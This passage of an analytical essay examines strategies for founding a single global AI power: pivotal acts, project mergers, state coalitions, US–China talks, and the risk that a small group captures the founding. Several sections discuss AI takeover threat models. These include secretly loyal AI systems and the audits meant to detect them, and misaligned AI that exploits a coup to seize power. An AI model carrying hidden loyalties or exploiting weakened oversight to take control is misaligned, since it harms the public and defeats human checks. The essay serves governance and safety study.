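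The figure of 41 per cent assumes that the developers' errors are independent, but they may hire from the same universities, read the same research and consult similar AI systems. If they always made the same judgement, the chance of a harmful act would fall back to 10 per cent. If they did so half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 25 per cent. But when their judgements are this closely linked, their agreement is also weaker evidence that an act is wise.

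It is also unclear how many developers to count. Probably only the front-runner could carry out a pivotal act at any moment. But if it declines, the next developer may gain the ability a few months later, so the count should include every developer that gets a chance before the race ends. Finally, Bostrom and colleagues assume that an act has the same value whoever performs it, which Critch denies. They also assume that nobody acts out of self-interest, but a developer that stands to gain power over the world has an additional reason to judge the act favourably.

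*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) argues that institutions often keep the curse under control. For example, a chemist can safely pass on a promising drug that may have side effects, because later trials are designed to find them. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for small chances of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he notes that future AI combines all three. Because there is little data about extreme risks, people rely on theoretical models and reach very different estimates, the most optimistic of which is likely to be far too high.

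### Remedies and their limits

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the bias. One way is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. Another is for each developer to consider what it would mean if its own decision settled the outcome. A third is to let a group or an existing institution decide, even if some members still disagree. In theory, a rule that only the tallest person may decide would also work, because the decision would no longer fall to whoever is most optimistic.

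*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* works out the second remedy using earlier research on juries. A developer's decision to act matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others probably judged the act harmful, so the developer should doubt its own favourable judgement. But if everybody reasoned like this and never acted, their inaction would reveal nothing about their judgements, and each would have a reason to act after all. In the stable solution, a developer who thinks the act is good goes ahead only with a certain probability.

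The table applies the post's formulas to five developers whose independent judgements are each right 75 per cent of the time. In this example, the act is equally likely to be good or harmful before anyone judges it, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| How the five decide | A harmful act goes ahead | A good act doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own judgement | 76% | 0.1% |
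| Each allows for what the others' inaction implies | 43% | 14% |
| Majority vote | 10% | 10% |

Carrying out a harmful pivotal act and missing a good one are unlikely to be equally bad. If a harmful act would be nine times as bad as a missed opportunity, a developer would need to be at least 90 per cent confident before acting. A single judgement that is right 75 per cent of the time can't justify that confidence, but pooled judgements could. If at least four of the five judgements favoured the act, the probability that they were right would be at least 96 per cent. Under a rule that required four votes in favour, a harmful act would go ahead less than 2 per cent of the time and a good one about 63 per cent of the time.

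These remedies suit a pivotal act against other developers badly, because it relies on surprise. The developer can't hold a vote among the projects it plans to shut down, and sharing its reasoning would warn them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest acting only if a majority of those able to act would probably approve, a rule that needs no communication. But they also mention reasons to give everyone affected a vote. The few developers able to carry out a pivotal act have chosen to acquire that ability, and people who thought it too dangerous may have stopped trying. Under a rule that counted all of humanity, a developer could act only if it believed that most people would let a private company or a foreign government forcibly shut down AI projects around the world.

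The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when every party has a veto. If five governments each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good agreement, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks it. A pivotal process that needed everyone's consent could be blocked this way, so requiring a large majority may be better than requiring unanimity.

Bostrom and colleagues also admit that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this concession as a reason to reject the principle. Part of the answer may be that people remember the successes better than the failures. More importantly, society could have recovered from most of the mavericks' mistakes, but it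 may not be able to recover from a failed pivotal act.

### A gradual takeoff and the time gained

The case for a pivotal act is strongest if one project suddenly becomes far more capable than all the others. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd worries that an attempt during a gradual takeoff would be weak, slow and liable to escalate. A front-runner that relies mostly on public research and has a four-month lead might be ahead by only a few months of ordinary progress. It could damage some of its rivals' projects, but the others would have time to hide their equipment, appeal to their governments or strike back, which could lead to war. Herd also worries that if nobody makes the attempt, systems that obey their owners would spread to more and more people, some of whom might attack first.

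Waiting for a larger advantage doesn't clearly solve the problem. If takeoff is gradual, rivals grow stronger during the wait and may discover the plan. If it is fast, the developer has little time for testing. A developer with a long lead and time to test would be in the best position to act, but it would also have time to negotiate instead.

A partial success might not last long. If an act destroyed 90 per cent of rivals' computing power and they then doubled their capacity every year, they would be back to their previous level in about 3.3 years, or about 20 months if they doubled it every six months. They would also know what to defend against, and the developer that attacked them would find it much harder to win their trust.

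Even successfully shutting down every other project may gain less time than planners hope. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* (first posted as *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*) describes a limited AI that removes all pressure from outside competitors so that its designers can carefully plan a more powerful system. Internal pressure could still lead the designers to choose that system's goals in a hurry. For example, one faction might fear that another will take over, or an ageing leader might want results soon.

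The longer a pivotal act delays the next superintelligent system, the more risk the act could justify. Suppose that system would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, whoever built it, and that safety work reduces this risk by a tenth each year. A pivotal act that gained two years would be worthwhile only if its own risk of catastrophe were below about 4.5 per cent. If it gained 20 years, the limit would be about 18 per cent. If the limited system used for the act were as dangerous as the one it was meant to delay, the act would not be worthwhile however long the delay.

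## Founding by merger, national takeover or treaty

Developers who share a project have no reason to shut each other down, so merging the competing projects could avoid much of the danger of a pivotal act. One state could force its companies into a single project, several states could build one together, or the main rivals could all sign an agreement. A wider membership leaves fewer hostile powers outside, but the arrangement takes longer to negotiate and more governments want a say in running it.

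### One state merges its companies

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, examines a merger in which the US government would either combine all the American projects or close all but the leader, so that only one organisation trained the most advanced models.

Merging the American companies into one project would end the race between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. Davidson and Hadshar think regulation could remove much of the pressure to race without a merger. Competition can improve safety, because companies scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

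The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power could lengthen the US lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also offset some of the gain from pooling. And a government that had promoted the merger to voters as a way to beat China would find it hard to pause when a pause was most needed.

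The racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman shows how much depends on the rival's reaction. Take four American companies and one Chinese project that all know one another's capabilities, with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5. The chance of disaster is 67 per cent with all five teams and 42 per cent once the Americans have merged. If the merger turns a commercial contest into a national one and raises enmity to 1, the chance goes back up to 67 per cent. (The model ignores the merged project's extra computing power.)

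Davidson and Hadshar worry most that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they must sell their best systems to keep customers. A single project could keep its best system for itself. It could also more easily give the system a secret loyalty, a hidden bias towards its developers or another small group, because few outsiders could detect it. The government could require the project to sell access and submit to oversight, but a later government could drop those rules.

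They conclude, with great uncertainty, that a merger would probably do more harm than good. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, but accept that a higher risk of AI takeover could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. They would also reconsider if regulation couldn't restrain the companies, or if the government could protect only one project from spies.

The strongest objection in the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's post is that every additional project is another chance to build a misaligned system. If each project carries an independent 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one misaligned system is 10 per cent with two projects and 26 per cent with six. The commenter who raised the objection thinks one such system could be enough to destroy or extort humanity, because doing either is easier than protecting it, and an aligned system that arrived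 three months earlier wouldn't help much.

A defender of the post replies that one responsible company could save the others by finding an alignment method they can copy. If each of five projects has an independent 40 per cent chance of solving alignment, the chance of success is 92 per cent when one solution is enough for everybody, and 1 per cent when all five must find their own. A single merged project would have a 40 per cent chance. The defender thinks the first case better describes present systems, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons able to end the world. Anyone founding a protective singleton would be working with such AI, which strengthens the argument for having few projects. But if the only project produced a misaligned system, no aligned system would exist to resist it.

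Later in the exchange, the commenter pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied and that customers had kept using them. The defender agreed that this was some evidence against relying on market pressure, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

Commenters also disagree about security. One supposes that spies have a 50 per cent chance of stealing a merged project's model. If they divided their efforts among three separate projects, they might have a 33 per cent chance against each, but a 70 per cent chance of stealing at least one model. The separate projects would be as secure as the merged one only if spies had no more than a 21 per cent chance against each. One defender of the post replies that security only has to be good enough, and expects that the US government could protect two to five projects well. A merged project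 might also employ more people than the companies it replaced, and any of them could leak.

Some commenters think the main advantage of a merger is that it would slow AI progress. One argues that fusion research stagnated for so long because a single reactor design dominated the competition for public money, though another thinks the necessary materials and electronics didn't exist. Even if a merger slowed progress, bureaucracy could delay safety work as much as everything else. Another commenter fears that the president would put the project under someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers.

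Some arrangements fall between one project and many. A national project could do only the basic training and safety testing, and share slightly less advanced models with companies that adapt and sell them. Or the government could require the leading company to let its competitors buy models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Davidson and Hadshar think that such measures, done well, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely. A government that wanted to found a singleton would therefore eventually have to abandon these measures, at the time they were most needed to prevent capture.

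### A coalition of states

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by William MacAskill and Hadshar, considers how the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's governing board is the obvious choice to decide what principles the AI follows and who can change them. If the AI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would control a system that might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other powers without bloodshed and seize the resources of space. The project could still give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

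Who runs a project affects whether anyone can stop it from founding a singleton. A company's own government can monitor it and take it over. If a government runs the project, other countries could threaten war or withhold essential parts of the chip supply chain until it shares its models. A coalition of countries is harder to stop because it has more military power, could control the entire chip supply chain and faces fewer adversaries. It is therefore more likely than any of its members alone to found a singleton, good or bad.

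MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition to a single government because the other members can resist if one becomes authoritarian. For example, if five governments had equal votes and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that at least three would do so, and command a majority, would be just under 1 per cent. But the protection disappears if one member holds most of the votes, or hosts the data centres and can ignore a vote it loses.

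They favour a coalition of democracies over a project run by the whole world. They think the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power, and that pushing for a global project might lead it to go ahead alone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people considered rule by a strong leader or the military a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

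They also argue that widening control from one person to 100 million is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while widening it further to 8 billion adds only one or two more. This is a reasonable way to think about the variety of moral views in government. It is much less useful for thinking about consent, because most people would still live under a world government they had no vote in. The excluded countries might fight to prevent that.

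Each country in the coalition would have a fixed share of the votes. Giving every country an equal vote would give people in each of about 100 small states at least 100 times as much voting power as Americans, which the United States would be unlikely to accept. Allocating votes by population would reward whichever country grew fastest, and advanced technology might let a government create citizens very quickly, including digital ones. Fixed shares prevent this but become unfair if populations change. A country that began with a tenth of the coalition's people and votes would still have only a tenth of the votes when it had half the people.

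Partly for this reason, MacAskill and Hadshar want the first constitution to expire after a set number of years. Their precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members signed interim agreements in 1964, and permanent ones took effect in 1973. Votes depended on investment. The United States had about 61 per cent at first, but on important questions it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent. The permanent agreements capped each member's vote at 40 per cent. An AGI project on the same model could begin with a few willing countries and an American share large enough to satisfy the US government. Its members could then agree on a lasting constitution with the help of advanced AI.

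The United States could not use satellites to rule its partners, so it still needed them when they renegotiated. A country that controlled a superintelligence might not need its partners. An expiry date would bind it only if the other members could enforce it themselves, for example because each held keys that the system needed to run.

Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes sharing ownership through the stock market instead. Private companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. This would require no new international organisation and would give foreigners a financial interest in the project's success. But shareholders vote according to their wealth, and MacAskill and Hadshar object that corporate boards were never meant to govern political power. A chief executive with a superintelligence might ignore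 the board. The host government could also seize the company once it became powerful enough, so foreign shareholders would need protection from both the government and the chief executive.

Shares and votes would not reassure a great power outside the coalition. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the prospect of a world government to tempt excluded countries to steal models, neglect safety or attack. They therefore want outsiders to receive large benefits from AGI and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, though they are reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power. Fearon's commitment problem applies to the guarantees, since the coalition could break them once it was strong enough. It applies less to benefits that outsiders receive early, such as medicines or power stations, because the coalition would find these harder to take back. MacAskill and Hadshar make these recommendations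 tentatively, and only for the case where the first project may become a world government.

### An agreement that includes the main rivals

In one way, the argument for merging American and Chinese projects is stronger than the argument for merging American companies. The US government can regulate a race between its own companies, as a commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post notes, but nobody can regulate a race between the two countries. The discussion also includes a warning that the two countries are very unlikely to agree to work together. One commenter expects that spies would take everything learned in the joint project back to secret laboratories at home, and that each government might put more effort into those laboratories than into the shared project.

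To prevent this, inspectors would have to find a secret project before it could overtake the joint one. If the secret project needed a year to do so, and the other members needed six months to stop it once they knew about it, the inspectors would have to find it within the first six months. With a 10 per cent chance of finding it each month, they would have a 47 per cent chance of finding it in time. With a 20 per cent chance each month, they would have a 74 per cent chance.

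The members would also have to be able to punish a cheat. Cheating doesn't pay if

d·P > (1 − d)·G,

where *d* is the chance of discovery in time, *P* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from getting away with it. At a 47 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty has to be slightly larger than the prize. At 74 per cent, a little over a third of the prize is enough. When the prize is control of the world, even a third may be more than the other members can credibly threaten against a country with nuclear weapons. Their best response might be to stop the project physically, by cutting off its chips or power, which brings back the danger of war.

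Members would also need to verify that nobody had given the shared system a secret loyalty. But an engineer with enough access to check might also be able to steal the system or install a loyalty of their own. An agreement only not to build superintelligence would require less, because countries could keep their separate armies and laboratories without having to trust a common system.

If a major power stays out, the effect depends on how far behind the members it is in developing AI. An outsider several years behind could do little to stop the founding except threaten war. One only months behind could build a rival system while the members were still arguing, and the members' inspections would slow only their own work. The members could offer it better terms, pause and hope it would do the same, or try to disable its project. American and Soviet negotiators faced this problem in 1946, when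 they failed to agree on the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy.

### Talks between the United States and China

In late 2026 the two governments were discussing much smaller steps. They held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next meeting would take place by November. The governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents.

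Even for this channel, both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on, the consultant Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks what the September summit achieved may be close to the most the relationship can support. In his view, China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

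Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes China's state news agency as saying that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account included no limits on military systems. It was also unclear whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side had explained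 how the agreement would work by 28 November.

Both countries were still competing as hard as before. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Three days earlier, his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry said this violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A second round of the AI dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

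An incident channel could prevent a war if, for example, an escaped American AI system damaged a Chinese power grid and Beijing mistook the damage for an attack. But by late November the two governments had announced nothing that gave either of them a right to inspect the other's projects or share control of them. And because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

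### Delay and bargaining over control

The three forms affect the dangers of a founding in different ways.

| Form | Dangers it can reduce | Dangers it can increase |
|---|---|---|
| One state merges its companies | Racing at home; several separate chances of building a misaligned system | A more hostile race abroad; capture, since no domestic competitor remains |
| A coalition of states | Racing among members; capture by one government | Attack by excluded powers; deadlock between members |
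| An agreement with the main rivals | War and racing between great powers | Long delay; theft of shared research; a secret breakaway project |

Delay is harmful mainly if the race continues during the negotiations. Suppose that talks take ten years, that other dangers have a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, and that safety work cuts a 20 per cent risk of misalignment by a tenth each year. If everyone pauses during the talks, the other dangers have about a 2 per cent chance of destroying humanity in that time, but the risk of misalignment falls to 7 per cent. The chance of a good outcome therefore rises from 80 to about 91 per cent. If nobody pauses and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that some project launches on its own, the chance of such a launch before the talks end is 65 per cent.

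Governments will probably take longest to agree on how to divide control, because a small difference in voting power could matter forever. A country that expects to pull ahead has a reason to stall, since it can demand a larger share later, while a country that expects to fall behind wants to sign at once. Governments may therefore find it easiest to agree while none of them knows who will win. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has less reason to share control, and the others have more reason to attack.

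## Capture of the founding by a small group

An agreement to share control of a protective singleton is worth little if the people running the project can make the system obey only them. This can happen even if alignment succeeds.

### Why the founding is the most exposed moment

Somebody has to decide whose instructions the system follows and what it does when those people disagree. Later generations in an ordinary state can correct a bad decision, but in a singleton the people who make the decision may also control every means of changing it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that usurpers could use AI to pursue their goals far into the future and so stay in power indefinitely. Foreign powers might prevent this if the usurpers held only one country, but a singleton faces no foreign powers.

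Until now, rulers have needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or talk to journalists. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back, because it couldn't run the country without the rest of society. A ruler whose soldiers, officials and workers were AI systems would not need this cooperation, and could even discard the accomplices who helped with the takeover. A government funded by AI would also have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as is often true of governments funded by oil.

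Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. A protective singleton would need most of these abilities. One motive for seizing power is the belief that a global catastrophe will follow if nobody does. The argument for a protective singleton is very close to this, so a founder could keep control of it and sincerely regard that as a safety measure.

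### Systems that put the leader first

The most overt way to capture a state is to equip it with AI systems that obey its leader above anyone else. This is possible only if the army or government uses AI widely and the leader has enough authority to set the rules the AI follows. A head of state is best placed to do this, though generals and heads of AI projects could do so within their own organisations.

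Capturing the founding might not be illegal. In one of the scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a government under military pressure buys robot soldiers that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. Davidson told AXRP that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the army, but that he can't be confident its text would forbid an army of robots that simply follow the president's orders.

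Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to follow the law, and organising automated forces so that no one person controls enough of them to stage a coup. High-stakes orders could need approval from several officials, and judges might have a veto. These rules are hard to write because both sides in a constitutional crisis claim that the law supports them, and an AI system may not know which of them is lying. Requiring a singleton to obey the law also protects nobody if its founders can rewrite the law.

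A coup could also succeed if most of the systems stayed neutral. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions because other soldiers didn't want to fight the apparent winner. Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated army could be enough if the rest did nothing during a crisis.

### Hidden loyalties

A less visible way to capture a singleton is to build in a secret loyalty, a danger that Davidson and Hadshar raise about a merged project. The executives of a leading AI project have the best opportunity to do this, but a government official, a senior employee or a foreign power might try. Making an AI secretly loyal takes much more skill than making it openly obedient, and Davidson and colleagues thought that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to do unnoticed in a prominent system. It becomes easier once AI does most of the research on new AI, because fewer people see how each system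 is made and a compromised generation can pass its loyalty on to the next. A singleton could therefore inherit a loyalty that somebody introduced years before the founding.

The main defence is an independent audit. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. The teams with access to its training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. Auditors therefore need deep access, and probably also their own AI that is nearly as capable as the project's. If a project has a very long lead, it might be impossible for anyone else to audit. Developers can also make tampering harder by dividing the work among separate teams and having several people review all the code.

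In the interview, Davidson gives some reasons to think a secret plot would be difficult. The plotters can't know what tests people will invent, and someone might discover the plot from a stored copy of the model five years later. Modern armed forces would also use hundreds of specialised AI systems, which may be very hard to control through one compromised model. Under a singleton, however, evidence found five years later would help only if someone could still act on it.

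### Exclusive access to the best systems

A small group might keep the most capable AI for itself. This is dangerous only if one project is far ahead of the others and a few people inside it control its strongest systems. The chief executive of such a project would have this control almost by default. A president or a general could demand it on grounds of national security.

A short lead might be enough for a small group to capture the founding. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, software alone will advance as much as it recently did in three years. A four-month lead would then be like the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The cost of building the most advanced models is also rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which favours a few very rich projects. But the number of developers near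 the frontier has grown. A database of the most expensive models lists four groups for the two decades to 2020 and more than twenty since. Davidson and colleagues mention this evidence but think the forces towards concentration are stronger.

Davidson is less sure that exclusive access could bring about a coup by itself, unless the AI could create new weapons very quickly. He thinks a leader would more likely use the AI's advice to get loyal AI systems into the government and the army.

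The remedy is to let more people use the best systems, although some abilities are too dangerous to release publicly. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing strategic advice widely, limiting military research to several government bodies, and giving powerful hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems. They strongly oppose giving any dangerous ability to only one actor.

A fictional example in *AI-Enabled Coups* combines all of these dangers. The US government merges the most advanced AI development into a single project and gives its director very broad authority. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later, fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has all future systems made secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, the director seizes the government. At each step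 he could tell himself that he was keeping a dangerous technology from people more likely to misuse it.

### Which safeguards secrecy and haste would remove

Davidson and colleagues believe that safeguards could make the risk very low if people start work on them early. A determined leader could remove some of them, but many usurpers are opportunists who would never attempt a coup without an easy chance. The table shows how well the main safeguards would work in a secret or rushed founding.

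| Safeguard | In a secret founding | In a rushed founding |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules on whom the system obeys | Outsiders can't read them or object | Conflicts between the rules remain unresolved |
| Independent audits for hidden loyalties | Few auditors, chosen by the project | Too little time for a thorough search |
| Separate teams and several reviewers | Possible | Leaders are tempted to drop them to save time |
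| Sharing the best systems with outsiders | Mostly impossible | Outsiders have little time to learn to use them |
| Oversight by legislators, courts and allies | Only a few people with clearance take part | Decisions come before overseers can react |

Kokotajlo has argued against developing artificial general intelligence in secret because secrecy makes a loss of control more likely and concentrates power. Most of the world's experts could not help check whether the system was aligned, and the public could not object to the choice of who would command it.

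Secrecy helps protect founders against theft and preventive attack, so openness can reduce the risk of capture but increase the risk of war. But a project can disclose whom its system obeys without disclosing how the system works. When information is too sensitive to publish, Davidson and colleagues propose that the project at least share it with many of its own employees, government officials, legislators from all the major parties, and expert bodies.

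One proposed safeguard is for governments to buy military AI from several independent developers, so that the systems can check one another. This would no longer work once a singleton was established, because no independent system could match it. Its founders would have to rely instead on dividing control within the project.

Good intentions are a poor substitute for these checks. People behave decently partly because they depend on others who can criticise them, refuse to help them or leave. Whoever controlled a singleton would escape most of that pressure, and a project that seemed likely to win such power would attract people who wanted it. Even if the founders behaved well, everyone else would be at their mercy, like slaves with a kind master. Most people are already at the mercy of a few nuclear-armed governments, as an advocate could point out, but those governments can still restrain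 one another.

### A world state without competitors

The economist Bryan Caplan explains why competitors matter in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argues that the totalitarian governments of the Soviet Union and China were very secure even while millions starved. In his account, totalitarian rule ended there because the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao were unwilling to keep sacrificing so many lives and so much wealth, not because its policies had failed.

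In Caplan's view, the new leaders softened largely because freer countries existed. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea has done, but it would then learn little from others and fall behind, perhaps far enough for a foreign power to remove it. A totalitarian world state would avoid this dilemma because its officials would have nothing better to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that new technology could solve the problem of succession by exposing secret doubters within the party or by keeping a dictator alive. AI that preserved its ruler's goals would have a similar effect.

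Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He reached these figures by judgement and admitted that they involved guesswork. The contrast between 0.1 and 25 per cent is less informative than it looks, because a world government of any kind could hardly exist alongside as many independent countries as there are today.

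The 25 per cent doesn't translate directly into a risk of capture either, because Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically and feared that it would decay later. That decay would belong to the residual hazard. He doubted that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep its monopoly long enough to subdue the others. If he was wrong, a singleton could begin without any democratic stage, and the danger at the founding might be greater than he thought. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that it could still turn totalitarian, and that no free country would then be left outside it.

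On the blog Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated his warning that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism. In the chapter, he accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he objects that people have often exaggerated how badly they needed drastic action.

### How bad capture would be

One view is that permanent capture could be as bad as extinction. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, says the inescapable dystopia Ord describes might be as bad as extinction or worse. Caplan notes that three quarters of Cambodians survived the Khmer Rouge, but thinks an eternity of such rule might be worse than no future at all.

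Capture might also be only a partial loss. Caplan concedes that drugs or genetic engineering could make people so docile that a regime would not need terror, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Someone who cares only about happiness might value that future highly, while someone who thinks a good future needs free people who can discover and correct their moral mistakes would value it much less.

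The most favourable case is a decent ruler who keeps the world safe, leaves people mostly alone and perhaps gives up power later. If whoever captured the singleton gave up control after 50 years, humanity would lose little of its long-term future, though the people who lived through those years might suffer greatly. The ruler would also have a selfish reason to prevent extinction, though a limited one, because a ruler served by machines could survive a plague that killed nearly everyone else.

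Founders can't know which kind of ruler they would get, so they have to average over the possibilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a free future has a value of 1. Of the possible captors, 30 per cent would be decent and leave a future worth 0.8, 50 per cent would be selfish and leave one worth 0.3, and 20 per cent would be cruel and leave one worth −1. The average is 0.19. With the break-even risk of 16 per cent from the earlier example, and no chance of destruction, founders could accept about a 20 per cent chance of capture. If a cruel ruler's future were worth −5, they could accept only about 10 per cent. The acceptable chance depends heavily on the worst rulers, and people who seize absolute power are probably worse than average.

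### How a human takeover could help an AI takeover

Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup could succeed with the help of AI that only seems to be aligned, and that the AI could then seize power from the people who staged the coup. In the interview, Davidson describes a president who believes that an automated army is loyal to him and uses it to take control. The president would have armed the AI and removed the people watching it, which a misaligned system acting alone would have to do for itself.

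The risks of capture and misalignment therefore can't simply be added. Suppose the chance of capture is 10 per cent, and the chance of misalignment is 10 per cent in an open project but 30 per cent if captors have shut out the auditors. A misaligned system then ends up in control 12 per cent of the time, and human captors 7 per cent of the time. Adding two separate risks of 10 per cent would count some failures twice and leave out the added risk of misalignment that comes with capture.

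Filan hopes that this danger would deter plotters. A company that hid a loyalty in its system would have to wonder whether the system was also hiding aims of its own, and the head of a successful AI company already has a comfortable life to lose. Davidson isn't convinced, because he expects people to be able to build in hidden loyalties before AI can develop and conceal its own goals without help, and because a company already selling its system everywhere has presumably accepted some risk of misalignment. But he agrees that a worried company might be unwilling to spread its AI as fast as a coup would require. That deterrent would disappear if everyone knew that alignment was solved, so progress on alignment could make capture more tempting unless safeguards against capture improved too.

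### Capture in a decentralised world

Capture is also a risk in a world without a singleton. Davidson told AXRP that countries such as China and Russia are at very high risk, because their leaders have already taken at least half of the steps towards complete control. Democracies can also become authoritarian, even without advanced AI. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian.

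A small group might not need a coup to take control. According to an interview summary by the writer Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar thinks elections could continue but no longer matter. Checks and balances developed over centuries to restrain people working at human speed, and a small elite with a vast AI workforce might get around them.

Most of the available assessments rank this risk against others instead of estimating its probability. Davidson considers AI-enabled coups the second most important danger from AI, after a takeover by AI itself and ahead of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He reasons that many people want power, while very few want everyone to die. He thinks extra work on preventing coups is worth more than extra work on preventing AI takeover, because fewer people work on preventing coups. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* places the problem among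 the world's most pressing and calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely", but describes its scope as highly uncertain.

A forum post, *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, ranks concentration of power above misalignment and offers a simulation in which the power of AI laboratories grows with their technical lead and the amount of human labour they displace. The post draws on a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could automate 57 per cent of US working hours, and uses a range of dates for the automation of manual work because experts disagree about robots. The simulation can show what follows from a forecast of automation, but it assumes how much political power laboratories gain by displacing workers.

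Dividing power among many countries makes it more likely that at least one will be captured, but much less likely that all will be. If six countries each had an independent 10 per cent chance of capture, there would be a 47 per cent chance that at least one was captured, but only a one in a million chance that all six were. People in the free countries could help the others, or at least set an example. The coups would not be fully independent, though, since the same technology would be available in every country. Caplan also warns that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, could be very stable, because none of them would have a freer neighbour.

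Davidson and colleagues think that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could ultimately give the coup's leaders control of the world. If that country had a 10 per cent chance of capture, and its new rulers then had a 50 per cent chance of dominating every other country, the decentralised world would face a 5 per cent risk of global capture from this source alone. A founding that removed this danger but had a 10 per cent risk of capture itself would add only 5 percentage points to the global risk. If the new rulers could never dominate the other countries, the founding would add the full 10.

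## Failed attempts and the world they leave behind

A small group can capture a singleton only if the attempt to found one succeeds. The attempt could also fail outright and leave several independent powers, much as before. Simple models usually assume that such a failure does little harm. Binder's timing model, for example, allows for failed attempts only if failure does little harm.

If a failed attempt leaves the founders where they started, the chance of failure does not affect whether an attempt is worthwhile. Suppose an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a 30 per cent chance of success and a 60 per cent chance of failing harmlessly. Only catastrophe and success matter, and success makes up three quarters of their combined probability. The attempt therefore improves humanity's odds if humanity's chance of survival without a singleton is less than three quarters of its chance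 with one.

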